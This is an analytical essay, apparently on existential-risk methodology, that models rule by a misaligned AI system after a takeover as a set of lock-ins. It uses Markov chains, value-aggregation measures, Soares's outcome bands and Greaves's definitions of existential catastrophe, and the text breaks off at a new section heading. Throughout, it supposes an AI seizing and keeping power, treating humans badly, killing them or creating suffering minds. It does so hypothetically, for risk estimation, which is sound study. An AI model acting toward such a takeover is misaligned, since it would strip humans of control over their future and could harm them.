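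Humans survive under the system for 100,000 years on average, but T with H counts as a lock-in only on much shorter horizons. The limit is about 5,100 years with a 95% threshold and about 10,500 years with a 90% threshold. Someone concerned with the next hundred generations could reasonably call this condition permanent, but on the entry's million-year horizon it is a temporary state before extinction.

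#### Eddies, abysses and trenches

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), who study environmental management, name these patterns in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. They divide a system's possible conditions into desirable and undesirable ones, then classify each condition by what the system can reach from it. In an eddy, the system can return to desirable conditions over and over but can't stay in them. In an abyss, it can reach them only a finite number of times. From a trench, it can never reach them again. In a shelter, conditions stay desirable forever without any effort.

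If T is desirable and H is not, the version with changing treatment is an eddy. If the system settles treatment once, T is a shelter and H is a trench. If humans eventually die out, X is a trench and T is part of an abyss. H is also part of the abyss if it can still lead back to T; otherwise, it is already a trench.

The classification also depends on which actions are available. Kittel and colleagues distinguish the default course of events from the courses that managers could bring about. In their simple model of atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy, managers can choose low growth or a change to clean energy. Removing one of those options could turn a recoverable condition into a trench.

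In the running case, the analyst has to decide who counts as a manager. If only humans do, they have no options, and the system's changing treatment of them is an eddy. If the system counts and could choose to treat people well forever, T and H are not an eddy, because the system could maintain T and could return to T from H. The same ambiguity affected Ord's definition of lock-in. An analyst who forecasts what will happen should use the probability that the system changes its treatment of people, rather than what it could do if it chose to.

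### How feedback can decide the number

The three versions assumed which moves were possible. In a fuller model, the rules of change would determine the number of endpoints. In a recent model of how people learn while using AI, for example, a single feedback loop can raise that number from one to two.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a learner who does some tasks alone and gives the rest to an AI. The learner's skill θ runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks delegated. The AI's skill is θₐ, Δ is how strongly skill decays without practice, and κ is how quickly the habit of delegating adjusts. The two equations are

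rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. In the second, the learner delegates more when the AI's work is better than the learner's own, and less when it is worse.

If the learner always delegates the same share, only the first equation matters, and skill settles at (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp) whether the learner starts as a near-beginner or a near-expert. With Δ = 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54.

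When the share of tasks delegated adapts to performance, there are two stable endpoints: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with complete delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. With θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, a learner whose skill is 0.5 is on the boundary when delegating a third of the tasks. A learner with that skill who starts by delegating 30% eventually masters the subject, and one who starts at 40% eventually loses all skill. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a more capable AI moves the boundary so that more starting points lead to the loss of skill, which changes the odds of reaching each endpoint but not the number of endpoints.

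The model is about individual learners and isn't evidence about AI rule, but a similar feedback is possible in the running case. Healthy and educated people might be more useful to the system, and the system might treat people better when they were useful. Good and bad treatment would then each sustain itself, and there would be two lock-ins. If treatment depended only on something unrelated to people's condition, such as how much land the system needed, this feedback would be missing and there might be only one lock-in.

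Huang and Vishnoi's main equations contain no random shocks. If shocks do occur, a large enough one could push someone across the boundary. For example, a year without access to AI might force a learner to start practising again. The analyst would then have to ask how often shocks that large occur within the horizon.

### Lock-ins inside other lock-ins

One lock-in can contain others. Suppose the system's rule has the exit rate the entry requires, 1 in 195,000 per century, treatment changes at the rates given earlier, and humans have a 0.1% chance of dying out each century. The outline shows each state's average duration under these assumptions.

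```
AI rule (T, H or X)             19.5 million years
 |
 +-- Humans alive (T or H)      100,000 years
 |    |
 |    +-- Good treatment (T)    1,000 years
 |    +-- Bad treatment (H)     500 years
 |
 +-- Humans extinct (X)         until AI rule ends
```

On a million-year horizon, AI rule is a lock-in, and so is X once the world has entered it. On a 5,000-year horizon, AI rule with living humans is a lock-in too. T and H would be lock-ins only on much shorter horizons, and few people would call a condition that lasts decades a lock-in.

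These states overlap. A world in X is also under AI rule, so the probability of AI rule already includes the probability of X. An inner state also can't outlast the state that contains it. But human extinction could outlast AI rule, because humans would still be extinct if an accident destroyed the system. X is the overlap between human extinction and AI rule, and neither of those two states contains the other.

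Greaves and MacAskill discuss extinction separately from "non-extinction persistent states". Their example of a superintelligence that either eliminates humans or permanently suppresses them includes both. In a nested list, the example would be one outer state with two inner ones, elimination and suppression.

Lock-ins that start gradually may also deepen over time. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines a world that commits itself to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead inexorably to a much more thorough lock-in. In the running case, the system might similarly secure its power in the first decade, settle its policy towards humans five centuries later, and end human life long after that. Each step would have its own date and its own last chance for somebody to change the result.

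Slow movement between inner states can also change the count. Suppose treatment could change in either direction, with a chance of one in a million per century. T and H would communicate, so the strict rule would count one lock-in. Yet whichever condition came first would have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, so on that horizon there would be two lock-ins inside the larger one. On a horizon of a billion years, the system would change its treatment about ten times on average, and the two would count as one.

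### When sub-states can be merged

An analyst who decides that T and H belong to one lock-in may want to merge them into one box with a single exit rate. This is safe if the chain is what Kemeny and Snell call "lumpable", meaning that the merged version is still a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from every starting point. Their condition for lumpability is the earlier test for sharing a box, which requires every state in one box to have the same total probability of moving to any given other box.

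In the Land of Oz example, each day is rainy, nice or snowy. The chance that tomorrow will be nice is one in four after either rain or snow, so rain and snow can be combined into one state, "bad weather", without making forecasts of good and bad days less accurate. Nice and snowy days can't be combined, because rain follows a nice day half the time but follows a snowy day only a quarter of the time. To forecast rain, the forecaster would need to know which of the two kinds of day it had been.

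In the version where humans eventually die out, T and H each lead to X at 0.1% per century, so they pass the test whether or not the system ever changes how it treats humans. Passing means only that the merged state predicts extinction correctly. Life in T may still be worth more or less than life in H.

Merging two states that fail the test can produce a large error. Suppose the chance of extinction per century is 0.01% in T and 1% in H, worlds are equally likely to start in either, and none move between them. The merged state's exit rate starts at about 0.5% per century, the average of the two. Worlds in H, where treatment is bad, die out much faster, so the survivors are increasingly in T and the merged rate falls toward 0.01%.

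| Centuries since the takeover | Share of surviving worlds in H | Merged exit rate per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.505% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.277% |
| 200 | 12% | 0.129% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.010% |

After 500 centuries, the rate has fallen below 0.02%, although neither of the two underlying rates has changed. An analyst who assumed a constant 0.505% would give humans an 8% chance of surviving those 500 centuries, but the correct figure is 48%. Over a million years, the analyst would call survival practically impossible, when its chance is about 18%.

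The arithmetic is like that in the earlier case, where an analyst who doesn't know a regime's exit rate lowers the estimate the longer the regime survives. Here, though, the analyst could learn the rate from how the system treats people, and merging the states discards that information.

The same merger would cause little error if the system changed its treatment often. With a 10% chance per century of moving from T to H and the same chance of moving back, the survivors stay almost evenly divided, and the merged rate drifts only from 0.505% to about 0.49%. T and H still fail the exact test, but the drift is too small to matter given how imprecisely most other numbers in the running case are known. Merging conditions is generally safer when the world moves between them much faster than it leaves the group.

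The starting odds matter too. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) discusses "weak lumpability", in which a merged process is a Markov chain from at least one set of starting odds but not necessarily from others. The example with frequent changes has this property. If the chance of bad treatment started at about 49%, the mix of surviving worlds would stay the same, so the merged exit rate would be exactly constant.

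*A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that merging a chain's states usually produces a process that is not a Markov chain, and that the number of possible groupings quickly becomes too large to search. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and ten states in 115,975. *Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) also identifies the main challenge as finding the right grouping and checking that it passes the test. In the running case, knowing what drives the system's treatment of humans will help an analyst more than searching through the possible groupings.

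### The case for one and the case for several

The main reason to count AI rule as one lock-in is that humans lose the power to decide their own future in T, H and X alike. Another reason is that the three may differ only in what happens to a tiny fraction of the resources the system controls. Greenblatt estimates in his notes for Redwood Research that keeping humans alive would probably delay a ruling system's industrial expansion by less than a month. That delay would deprive the system of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. If value is roughly proportional to resources, what the system does with its other resources matters far more than how it treats humans. Counting once also makes sense to anyone who thinks that futures are either very good or nearly worthless, an idea of Bostrom's that Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects.

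The argument about resources is much weaker for anyone who cares especially about the people alive at the time of the takeover or their descendants. Greenblatt's rough guess is that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction, so most takeovers would leave survivors, whose lives could go very differently. Herrington concedes that planners today and people living under AI rule would probably find it very hard to distinguish some of the endgames, partly because of misinformation. He lists them separately anyway because their moral outcomes vary so much.

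MacAskill points out in his essay for Forethought that calling an AI takeover bad for the long term requires judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to compare a future under American hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony. By the same reasoning, an analyst who counts the two hegemonies as separate lock-ins should either do the same for AI rulers with very different goals or explain why those goals matter less.

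The most practical reason to count several is that a single entry can hide the benefits of a policy. Forethought divides the value of an action x, compared with a baseline b, into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving the futures in which it doesn't happen.

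Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy leaves the chance of a takeover at 10% but raises the chance of good treatment afterwards from 40% to 60%. If every takeover counts as a catastrophe, P stays at 90% and K doesn't change, so both terms in the formula are zero. The policy appears worthless because the formula has no term for differences between catastrophes. That is acceptable if those differences are negligible, but an analyst who thinks they may matter needs to count rule by a misaligned system as at least two lock-in states.

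In the running case, the analyst could sensibly use one outer entry for the system's rule and list T, H and X inside it, since the rule is the feature most likely to last. X should have its own exit rate because nothing leads back from it to living humans. T and H should become separate lock-ins if the evidence suggests that the system would settle on one treatment of humans for the whole horizon. If it would keep changing its treatment, they should remain conditions within one lock-in, though the analyst may still track them separately to estimate a policy's effect.

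#### Whether a relative count is empty

A critic might object that the number of lock-ins isn't a fact about the future if it depends on the counting rule. An analyst could count AI rule as one lock-in, two or none by choosing the rule and time horizon to fit.

But many ordinary counts depend on such choices. The number of lakes in Finland depends on how large a body of water has to be and on whether two lakes joined by a channel count as one, yet surveyors who agree on both points can still get the number wrong. Likewise, once analysts have fixed the rule, the description and the horizon, the number of lock-ins depends on which states can lead to which others. If the system would change how it treats people every few centuries, T and H are not two lock-ins on a million-year horizon, and an analyst who said they were would make bad predictions about how people would live.

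The objection does succeed against arguments that rely on the count alone. Globaia observes that most of the scenarios on its map involve surrendering control. If the mapmakers had split each scenario in which humans keep control into several more specific ones, the scenarios that involve surrendering it might have been a minority, even though no future would have become more or less likely. Two analysts can also agree on every transition probability and still report different counts because one uses a time horizon of centuries and the other uses millions of years. They can avoid a pointless dispute by stating the counting rule and the horizon with the number, as in "one lock-in by closed set, over a million years".

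## Valuing a lock-in whose conditions change over time

An analyst who counts the system's rule as one lock-in, and its treatment of humans as a condition that can change within it, still has to judge how good or bad the lock-in is. The rule could be certain to last a million years while life under it improved and worsened dozens of times. The lock-in's value would then depend on how often the treatment changed and how the analyst adds up good and bad periods, and the system's initial treatment of people might hardly matter.

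### When good and bad treatment alternate

Suppose 0 is the value of a world with no civilisation and 100 is the value of the best civilisation possible. A century of good treatment (T) is worth +20 and a century of bad treatment (H) is worth −10, so H is worse than no civilisation. The system can't lose power, and humans can't die out. In each century, the system has a 2% chance of changing from T to H and a 1% chance of changing from H to T. These numbers are invented. Treatment changes more slowly here than in the earlier version with alternating treatment.

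In the long run, moves from T to H must be as common as moves back. If s is the share of time in T, then

0.02 × s = 0.01 × (1 − s)

so s is one third, and the world spends the other two thirds of its time in H. The average value is

(1/3 × 20) + (2/3 × −10) = 0

Periods of good treatment last 5,000 years on average, and periods of bad treatment last 10,000. Over a million years their values roughly cancel out, so the system's rule is worth about as much as an empty world, although no single century of it is worth 0.

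As in the earlier version, the effect of the starting condition fades. After n centuries, the chance of good treatment is 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.97ⁿ) in a world that started in T, and 1/3 − (1/3 × 0.97ⁿ) in a world that started in H, where 0.97 is 1 minus the sum of the two rates of change. Since T is worth 30 points more than H, the gap in expected value between the two worlds is 30 × 0.97ⁿ.

| Years since the takeover | Expected value if treatment started good | Expected value if it started bad | Gap |
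|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 14.7 | −7.4 | 22.1 |
| 5,000 | 4.4 | −2.2 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The gaps for every century add up to 30 / 0.03, or 1,000 value-centuries, where a value-century is one point on the scale for one century. If the system could never change its treatment, the gap would stay at 30 points for 10,000 centuries and add up to 300,000 value-centuries. The system's rule is equally permanent in both cases, but persuading it to start with kind treatment is worth 300 times as much in the second.

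### The objection that value wanders

Tarsney raises this kind of case as a possible problem for longtermism in a passage headed "Neutral Attractors". MichaelA (2021) quotes it in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a forum discussion of an early version of Tarsney's paper. For an action to have great long-run value, the state it aims at and the alternative must both tend to last and must differ a good deal in expected value. A large interstellar civilisation might well last, but its norms and institutions might not stay healthy. If civilisations move unpredictably between high and low value, the expected value of a large one could be close to zero, and people today could have lasting effects "but not effects that matter (in expectation)".

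MichaelA points out that "low" value must mean negative value here. If H were worth +5 instead of −10, conditions would still change over time, but their average value would be +10, so over a million years the civilisation would be worth 100,000 value-centuries more than an empty world.

In the published paper, Tarsney replies that the good and bad parts would have to balance almost exactly, which is improbable. The alternating case supports him, because a small change in one rate moves its average away from 0. If the chance of changing from H to T were 1.1% per century instead of 1%, the world would spend 35.5% of its time in T, the average would be +0.65, and the total over a million years would be about 6,450 value-centuries. At 0.9%, the total would be about −6,900. A permanent change of a tenth of a percentage point in one rate therefore affects the total more than six times as much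 as the difference between a kind start and a harsh one. Anyone hoping to influence how the system treats people would do better to look for something that would keep affecting its decisions, such as a lasting reason for it to keep people healthy.

The reply works well for the question of whether civilisation should exist, but less well for the question of who should rule. Suppose that human government also moved between good and bad conditions, with the same long-run average as rule by the system. Preventing the takeover would then have no lasting value, even if both averages were +40. Exact equality would again be a coincidence, but a sceptic could claim to have no idea which average is higher, and so give both the same expected value. Answering the sceptic requires a reason to expect one kind of ruler to do better than the other.

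MichaelA drew a related lesson from the model, that preventing bad governments and values may deserve somewhat less priority, because whether civilisation exists seems much harder to reverse than whether its government or values are good. Another participant, jackmalde, objected that a lock-in is stable by definition, and that the paper offered little argument that political institutions would be easy to undo. MichaelA explained that the doubt was about how many apparent lock-ins are real. In the running case, this doubt applies more to how the system treats people than to its rule, since it has a strong interest in keeping power but perhaps not in keeping any particular policy towards humans.

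The case for preventing extinction would still hold if good conditions were easier to maintain than bad ones, as MichaelA also notes. Suppose the chance of changing from T to H were only 0.1% per century, with the chance of changing back still 1%. The world would then spend 91% of its time in T, and the long-run average value would be +17.3. A harsh start would reduce total value by about 2,700 value-centuries compared with a kind one, while human extinction at the start would reduce it by about 173,000 compared with the long-run average. But it's not obvious why a misaligned ruler would find kindness easier to maintain than cruelty.

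### Five ways to sum up a changing future

An average of 0 could describe a world that alternates between comfort and misery, or one where nothing of value ever happens. Whether those are equally good depends on the measure. Five common ones can disagree even about two simple futures, both under the same permanent ruler:

- **Late kindness.** The system treats humans badly for 10,000 years and then well for the remaining 990,000.
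- **Early kindness.** The system treats humans well for 500,000 years. Then the last of them die out peacefully, and nothing of value follows.

| Measure | Late kindness | Early kindness | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over a million years | 197,000 | 100,000 | Late |
| Average per century while humans exist | 19.7 | 20 | Early |
| Worst century | −10 | 0 | Early |
| Sum discounted at 1% per century | 98 | 2,000 | Early |
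| Average weighted by resources that grow with the cube of time | 20.0 | 1.25 | Late |

The total is the natural measure for someone who thinks that every good or bad century counts equally, whenever it comes. Dividing the total by the length of the horizon gives an average that ranks futures in the same order as the total. The average in the table instead divides by the time during which humans exist, so early extinction does not lower it. That is a serious fault in a measure for comparing existential risks, though this average would suit a historian studying how well the system governed.

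Scoring a lock-in by its worst century leaves out how long the misery lasts. The alternating case scores −10 whether bad treatment takes up two thirds of the time or a thousandth of it, so the measure would show no benefit from a policy that made bad periods rarer. An analyst might still choose it because no amount of later comfort seems to make up for an age of misery, but counting each negative point double is a less extreme way to give priority to suffering. With that weighting, the alternating case averages −6.7 instead of 0, and an analyst who had been indifferent between that world and an empty one would prefer the empty one.

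Even a discount of 1% per century puts 63% of all the weight on the first 10,000 years, when late kindness is at its worst. In Tarsney's model, the discount reflects the chance of a cancelling event, not a view that later people matter less. If the transition table already includes the chances of leaving a state, discounting the results for those chances would count them twice.

Weighting by resources has the opposite effect. If resources grow with the cube of time, as they roughly do in Tarsney's main model, the first half of a million-year period accounts for only a sixteenth of the resources used, so early kindness counts for very little. The value those resources could produce is also very uncertain. Tarsney considers one scenario in which an average star supports 300 million people and another in which it powers computers running the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives.

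Even the order of events can reverse a ranking. Half a million years of T followed by half a million of H has the same total, average and worst century as the same two periods in the opposite order. The discounted sum is much higher when the good period comes first (2,000 against −1,000), while weighting by resources gives a higher value when it comes last (18.1 against −8.1).

In the running case, however, humans might never share in the growth. If the system kept them in a few regions of the Earth while it settled the galaxy, their numbers and the amount of value they had would stay about the same for a million years. All the growth would belong to the system, so the analyst would need to know whether any of it was valuable.

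A similar problem arises when an analyst values only human lives. Tarsney's model leaves out the welfare of non-human animals. He thinks including it would be unlikely to change his results by more than a factor of about 100, though he says this is far from obvious. MichaelA finds it quite plausible that the change would be larger, or even that some actions that seem good would turn out to be bad. The scores of +20 and −10 have the same limitation, because they describe only how the system treats humans.

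### What an AI-run civilisation would be worth

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects an AI system that disempowered or even killed humanity to go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. A takeover would therefore probably change who runs civilisation rather than whether one exists. Someone who thinks any civilisation is better than none, but that nobody can predict how good one will be, has no reason to regard an AI takeover as a long-term loss.

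MacAskill suspects that most readers will think an AI civilisation is worse. They might add that all human-directed futures resemble one another far more than they resemble any AI-directed one. He answers that human-directed futures probably vary enormously in value too, including those that are equally easy to imagine now.

Some of those human futures are very bad. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A misaligned system that cared only about mathematics would have no such motive. The right comparison for the running case is therefore what humans would actually have done with their freedom, averaged over good and bad possibilities.

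#### Soares's outcome bands

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives the best-known argument that a future shaped by a misaligned AI would be nearly worthless. He sorts futures into seven bands by what happens to the part of the universe that humanity could reach. His collaborator Rob Bensinger devised many of the bands.

| Band | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
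| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling reachable space with flourishing civilisations of ordinary humans |
| Pretty good | Worse than weak utopia, but at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than pretty good but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
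| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space, but not close to the worst possible |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to produce a future in the unconscious "meh" band, and he gives strong dystopia practically no chance. He thinks it would by default fill space with something pointless, such as vast numbers of tiny molecular shapes that happened to satisfy its goals. Developers train AI systems to succeed at chosen tasks, and he sees little reason for the resulting goals to overlap with human ones. He expects more overlap even with aliens, because evolution would have shaped them as it shaped us. Overlap could make a future better or worse, since a ruler who cares about conscious beings can also want to hurt them.

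Soares also doubts that such a system would be conscious. To show that something can steer the world without experiencing anything, he imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips, and goes back to start again if it hasn't. The machine has no thoughts, yet anyone watching the one history it doesn't restart would see it overcome every obstacle. He is about 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

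The thought experiment shows only that powerful steering without consciousness is possible in principle. Soares bases the 90% on a theory of consciousness that he admits is incomplete and doesn't set out. His numbers are one informed person's opinion, and he calls them rough and unstable.

One reader of his forecast gave misaligned AI a 60% chance of leading to unconscious "meh", a 10% chance of conscious "meh" and a 30% chance of weak dystopia. Before adjusting for other people's views, the reader would have rated unconscious "meh" and weak dystopia about equally likely, because developers often train AI systems to predict humans or to meet some other target that resembles human values without matching them. A system that pursued such a target to extremes might fill the universe with distorted versions of things people care about, including minds. Another participant replied that a conscious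 mind is very complicated to build, so the possible targets that involve no minds would far outnumber those that do.

Who is right matters because a modest chance of dystopia can determine whether the result is positive or negative. If conscious "meh" is worth +5, unconscious "meh" 0 and weak dystopia −10 (invented values again), the reader's forecast gives an average of −2.5. If weak dystopia is worth only −1, the average is +0.2. Another reader gave up on forecasting partly for this reason. To use the bands, people had to combine a prediction of what would happen and a judgment of what is good in a single number, so two readers could disagree about the number without knowing whether their predictions or their values differed.

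The bands are also hard to apply to a future that alternates between T and H, because each band covers a whole future. An analyst would first have to combine the periods into one overall measure, and the choice of measure could change which band the future falls in.

At the other end of the scale, Soares gives a 100% chance of utopia if humans succeed in directing superintelligence towards what they would ideally want. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* replies that this may hold under a very strong definition of alignment, but that otherwise society would also need the will and the capacity to pursue ideal values. If so, the future that humanity loses in a takeover is worth less than 100 on average, so the takeover does less harm, though it is still harmful.

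#### How an AI-run civilisation might be good

Soares's doubts about consciousness don't rule out a possibility Greaves describes, in which a system with no feelings of its own takes over, humans die out, and the system then creates large numbers of other beings with very good lives. She credits the point to the philosopher Adam Bales. From an impartial point of view, what matters is that many beings fare well throughout the long future, whether or not the ruler is one of them.

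This is only a possibility, and a misaligned system would need some reason to create such beings and make them happy. It might need workers, but workers can be miserable. MacAskill expects rulers with advanced technology to design subjects who approve of them, which would make contentment easy to produce. Whether designed contentment deserves a high score is an ethical question that analysts can't settle by forecasting. An analyst who values only pleasant experience might give such a world +60, while one who values freedom might give it a score near 0.

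These judgements can easily matter more than how humans fare. If the system's own civilisation contributed one point every century, that would add 10,000 value-centuries over a million years, ten times the benefit of a kind start in the alternating case. An analyst should therefore give the system's civilisation its own line in the valuation, even if the entry is 0, so that readers can see the assumption.

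### Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe

Many risk lists record only whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Greaves asks what that label should mean, and her distinctions matter most for a future whose conditions might change.

She measures the value of humanity's future by how much the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An event is a catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of that value. She doesn't fix the fraction, but suggests that either 50% or 90% would be reasonable. The loss can be measured ex post, as the value actually lost once everything has happened, or ex ante, as the expected value lost given the probabilities at the time.

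In the running case, suppose that human government would have been worth an average of 50 points per century over the next million years, that extinction is worth 0, and that the system's own civilisation adds nothing. If treatment alternates as before, the expected value after the takeover is close to 0, so the takeover destroys about 100% of the expected value and is a catastrophe on either threshold. The ex post verdict would almost certainly be the same, because over a million years good and bad treatment would nearly balance. In about 95% of such worlds, the average would be within 2.3 points of 0, a loss of between 95% and 105%.

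Suppose instead that the system settles its treatment of humans once, with a one-third chance of choosing T. The expected value is again 0 and the ex ante loss 100%, but the actual loss will be 60% if the system chooses T and 120% if it chooses H. With a 90% threshold, the takeover is certain to be a catastrophe ex ante but has only a two-thirds chance of being one ex post. Two analysts who agree on every number could therefore list different probabilities of catastrophe if one uses the ex ante loss and the other the ex post loss.

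Greaves thinks either definition is reasonable, but she notes that the ex post one can count an everyday act as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. If one of those children grows up to found a permanent tyranny, helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. This is a strange way to talk, but it doesn't imply that helping was irrational, since nobody could have known.

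#### Learning about a lock-in

An ex ante definition needs a rule for how an event changes the probabilities. In Greaves's example "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still rationally hopes to overthrow it. The definition needs to specify whether their discovering the truth would also count as a catastrophe.

The running case has a similar problem if survivors don't know whether the system still depends on human engineers. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that its rule is permanent and an 80% chance that they will soon regain control. The future is worth 0 in the first case and 50 in the second, so its expected value is 40. Then they find plans for the system's private power stations and raise their estimate of the chance of permanent rule to 98%. The expected value falls to 1, a loss of 97.5%.

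That fall comes from conditioning, which means keeping only the possible worlds in which the survivors find the plans and rescaling their probabilities. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which is based on what finding the plans would cause. Finding them wouldn't cause any power stations to be built, so the chance of permanent rule stays at 20% and the expected value stays at 40. Under imaging, the discovery is therefore bad news but not a catastrophe, and the catastrophe was the takeover.

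Another solution is to use objective chances instead of anyone's evidence. The chance of recovery was already low before the survivors found out, so the discovery didn't change it. As with the definition of lock-in, these can't be the chances of fundamental physics. Greaves suggests the kind of chance that President Kennedy had in mind when he put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But the chance of the same event might differ between biology, psychology and social science, and it's unclear which should count. The same difficulty arises in using an informed observer to define lock-in, as was done earlier, because someone has to decide how much the observer knows. Greaves leans towards evidence and imaging, mainly because they avoid this problem.

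#### Lost expected value or lost potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves examines three things this might mean and finds that only one works.

If potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back. Limiting the definition to realistic possibilities avoids this absurdity but requires deciding how probable a future must be to count. In one example, a dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best future is still possible, yet most people would call the dictatorship a catastrophe.

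The same case poses no problem if potential means expected value. Suppose a misaligned system has a 1% chance of handing back power soon after the takeover, restoring a future worth 50 points per century, and that its rule is otherwise worth 0. The takeover reduces expected value from 50 to 0.5, a loss of 99%. If the system then hands back power, expected value returns to 50. Greaves would call the takeover a catastrophe and the return of power an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for the positive counterpart of an existential catastrophe.

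Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this definition because many catastrophes are bad precisely when people don't act well. Under this definition, as with Ord's test for lock-in, the result depends on whether the ruler is human. A human dictator could give up power, so his rule would not reduce humanity's potential, while a misaligned system's rule would destroy it even if life under the two were identical.

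#### Small baselines and short disasters

The definition based on expected value gives an odd result if an analyst applies it after the takeover. In the alternating case, the expected future is worth about +667 value-centuries in T and about −333 in H. A change from T to H therefore destroys 150% of the expected value of humanity's future, so each one counts as an existential catastrophe. About 67 such changes would occur in a million years, each eventually followed by a eucatastrophe.

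The percentage is large because the loss of 1,000 value-centuries is measured against a future that was already worth very little. If the chance of changing from H to T were 1.5% per century, a future that starts in T would be worth about 29,000 value-centuries, and a change to H would destroy only 3% of it. An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring every loss against what humanity could expect before the takeover, about 500,000 value-centuries. A change from T to H is then a loss of 0.2%.

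Greaves also considers requiring the loss to be permanent. Her test case is a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200, but the total loss could be as great as from extinction. She still includes permanence in her preferred definition because it focuses attention on realistic dangers, and she regards this case as unrealistic. A ruling AI system that could run huge numbers of digital minds at once could do something similar more easily. It might create and discard more suffering minds in its first century than the number of humans who would ever live, and then govern everyone well for a million years. A permanence requirement would exclude that first century from the list of catastrophes, so an analyst of AI rule has good reason to drop the requirement.

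## Combining lock-ins into one risk estimate

After giving each lock-in a probability and a value, an analyst has to combine them. Adding the probabilities is easy if no future is counted twice. The harder problems are telling whether the wording of the list has raised or lowered the probabilities, and deciding whether one total can usefully cover both extinction and dictatorship.

### Overlapping probabilities

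Suppose an analyst gives AI-caused extinction a probability of 4%, AI takeover 6% and permanent totalitarianism 3%. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section that don't come from a named source.) They add up to 13%, but the labels overlap. There is a 3% chance that a system takes over and then kills everyone, and a 1% chance that it takes over and permanently monitors and controls the surviving humans. The sum counts both of these twice. Extinction and permanent totalitarianism can't both happen, so the total is

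4 + 6 + 3 − 3 − 1 = 9

The chance of at least one of the three is therefore 9%, not 13%. A partition avoids the subtraction because each future goes in exactly one row.

| Outcome | Probability | Labels it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, then human extinction | 3% | Extinction, takeover |
| AI-caused extinction without a takeover | 1% | Extinction |
| AI takeover, then totalitarian rule over surviving humans | 1% | Takeover, totalitarianism |
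| AI takeover, then looser rule over surviving humans | 2% | Takeover |
| Permanent totalitarian rule by humans | 2% | Totalitarianism |
| None of these | 91% | None |

Extinction might happen without a takeover if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen. The rows that fit a label add up to the original figure for that label.

The partition also needs a method for classifying futures that pass through several rows. If a system ruled surviving humans for 100,000 years before they died out, the future could go in the row for looser rule or the row for extinction. The analyst can classify every future by its condition at the end of the horizon or by the first lock-in it enters, but has to use the same method for every row.

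Without knowing how the three risks overlap, an analyst could say only that the total was between 7% and 13%. It can't be below 7% because extinction and permanent totalitarianism exclude each other and their probabilities sum to 7%. Treating the three risks as independent would give 1 − (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.97), or 12.5%, which is close to the 13% sum. Small independent risks rarely coincide, but these often do because a takeover is one of the main ways AI could cause extinction.

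Sienicki and Sienicki define the total the same way, as the chance that at least one of their three permanent losses occurs: extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human agency. They warn that multiplying the chances of avoiding each loss doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding all three. If humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding each loss after an AI disaster, multiplying would give a 73% chance of avoiding all three. The actual chance could be as low as 70%, if no two losses ever occurred together, or as high as 90%, if all three always did.

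They also divide the total by whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe happens first. Suppose there is an 8% chance of such a catastrophe, and a 25% chance that at least one of the three permanent losses would follow it. This route contributes 0.08 × 0.25, or 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that humans gradually and permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 5%. An analyst who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss the 3%, which is more than half of the total.

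### Forecasts of different events

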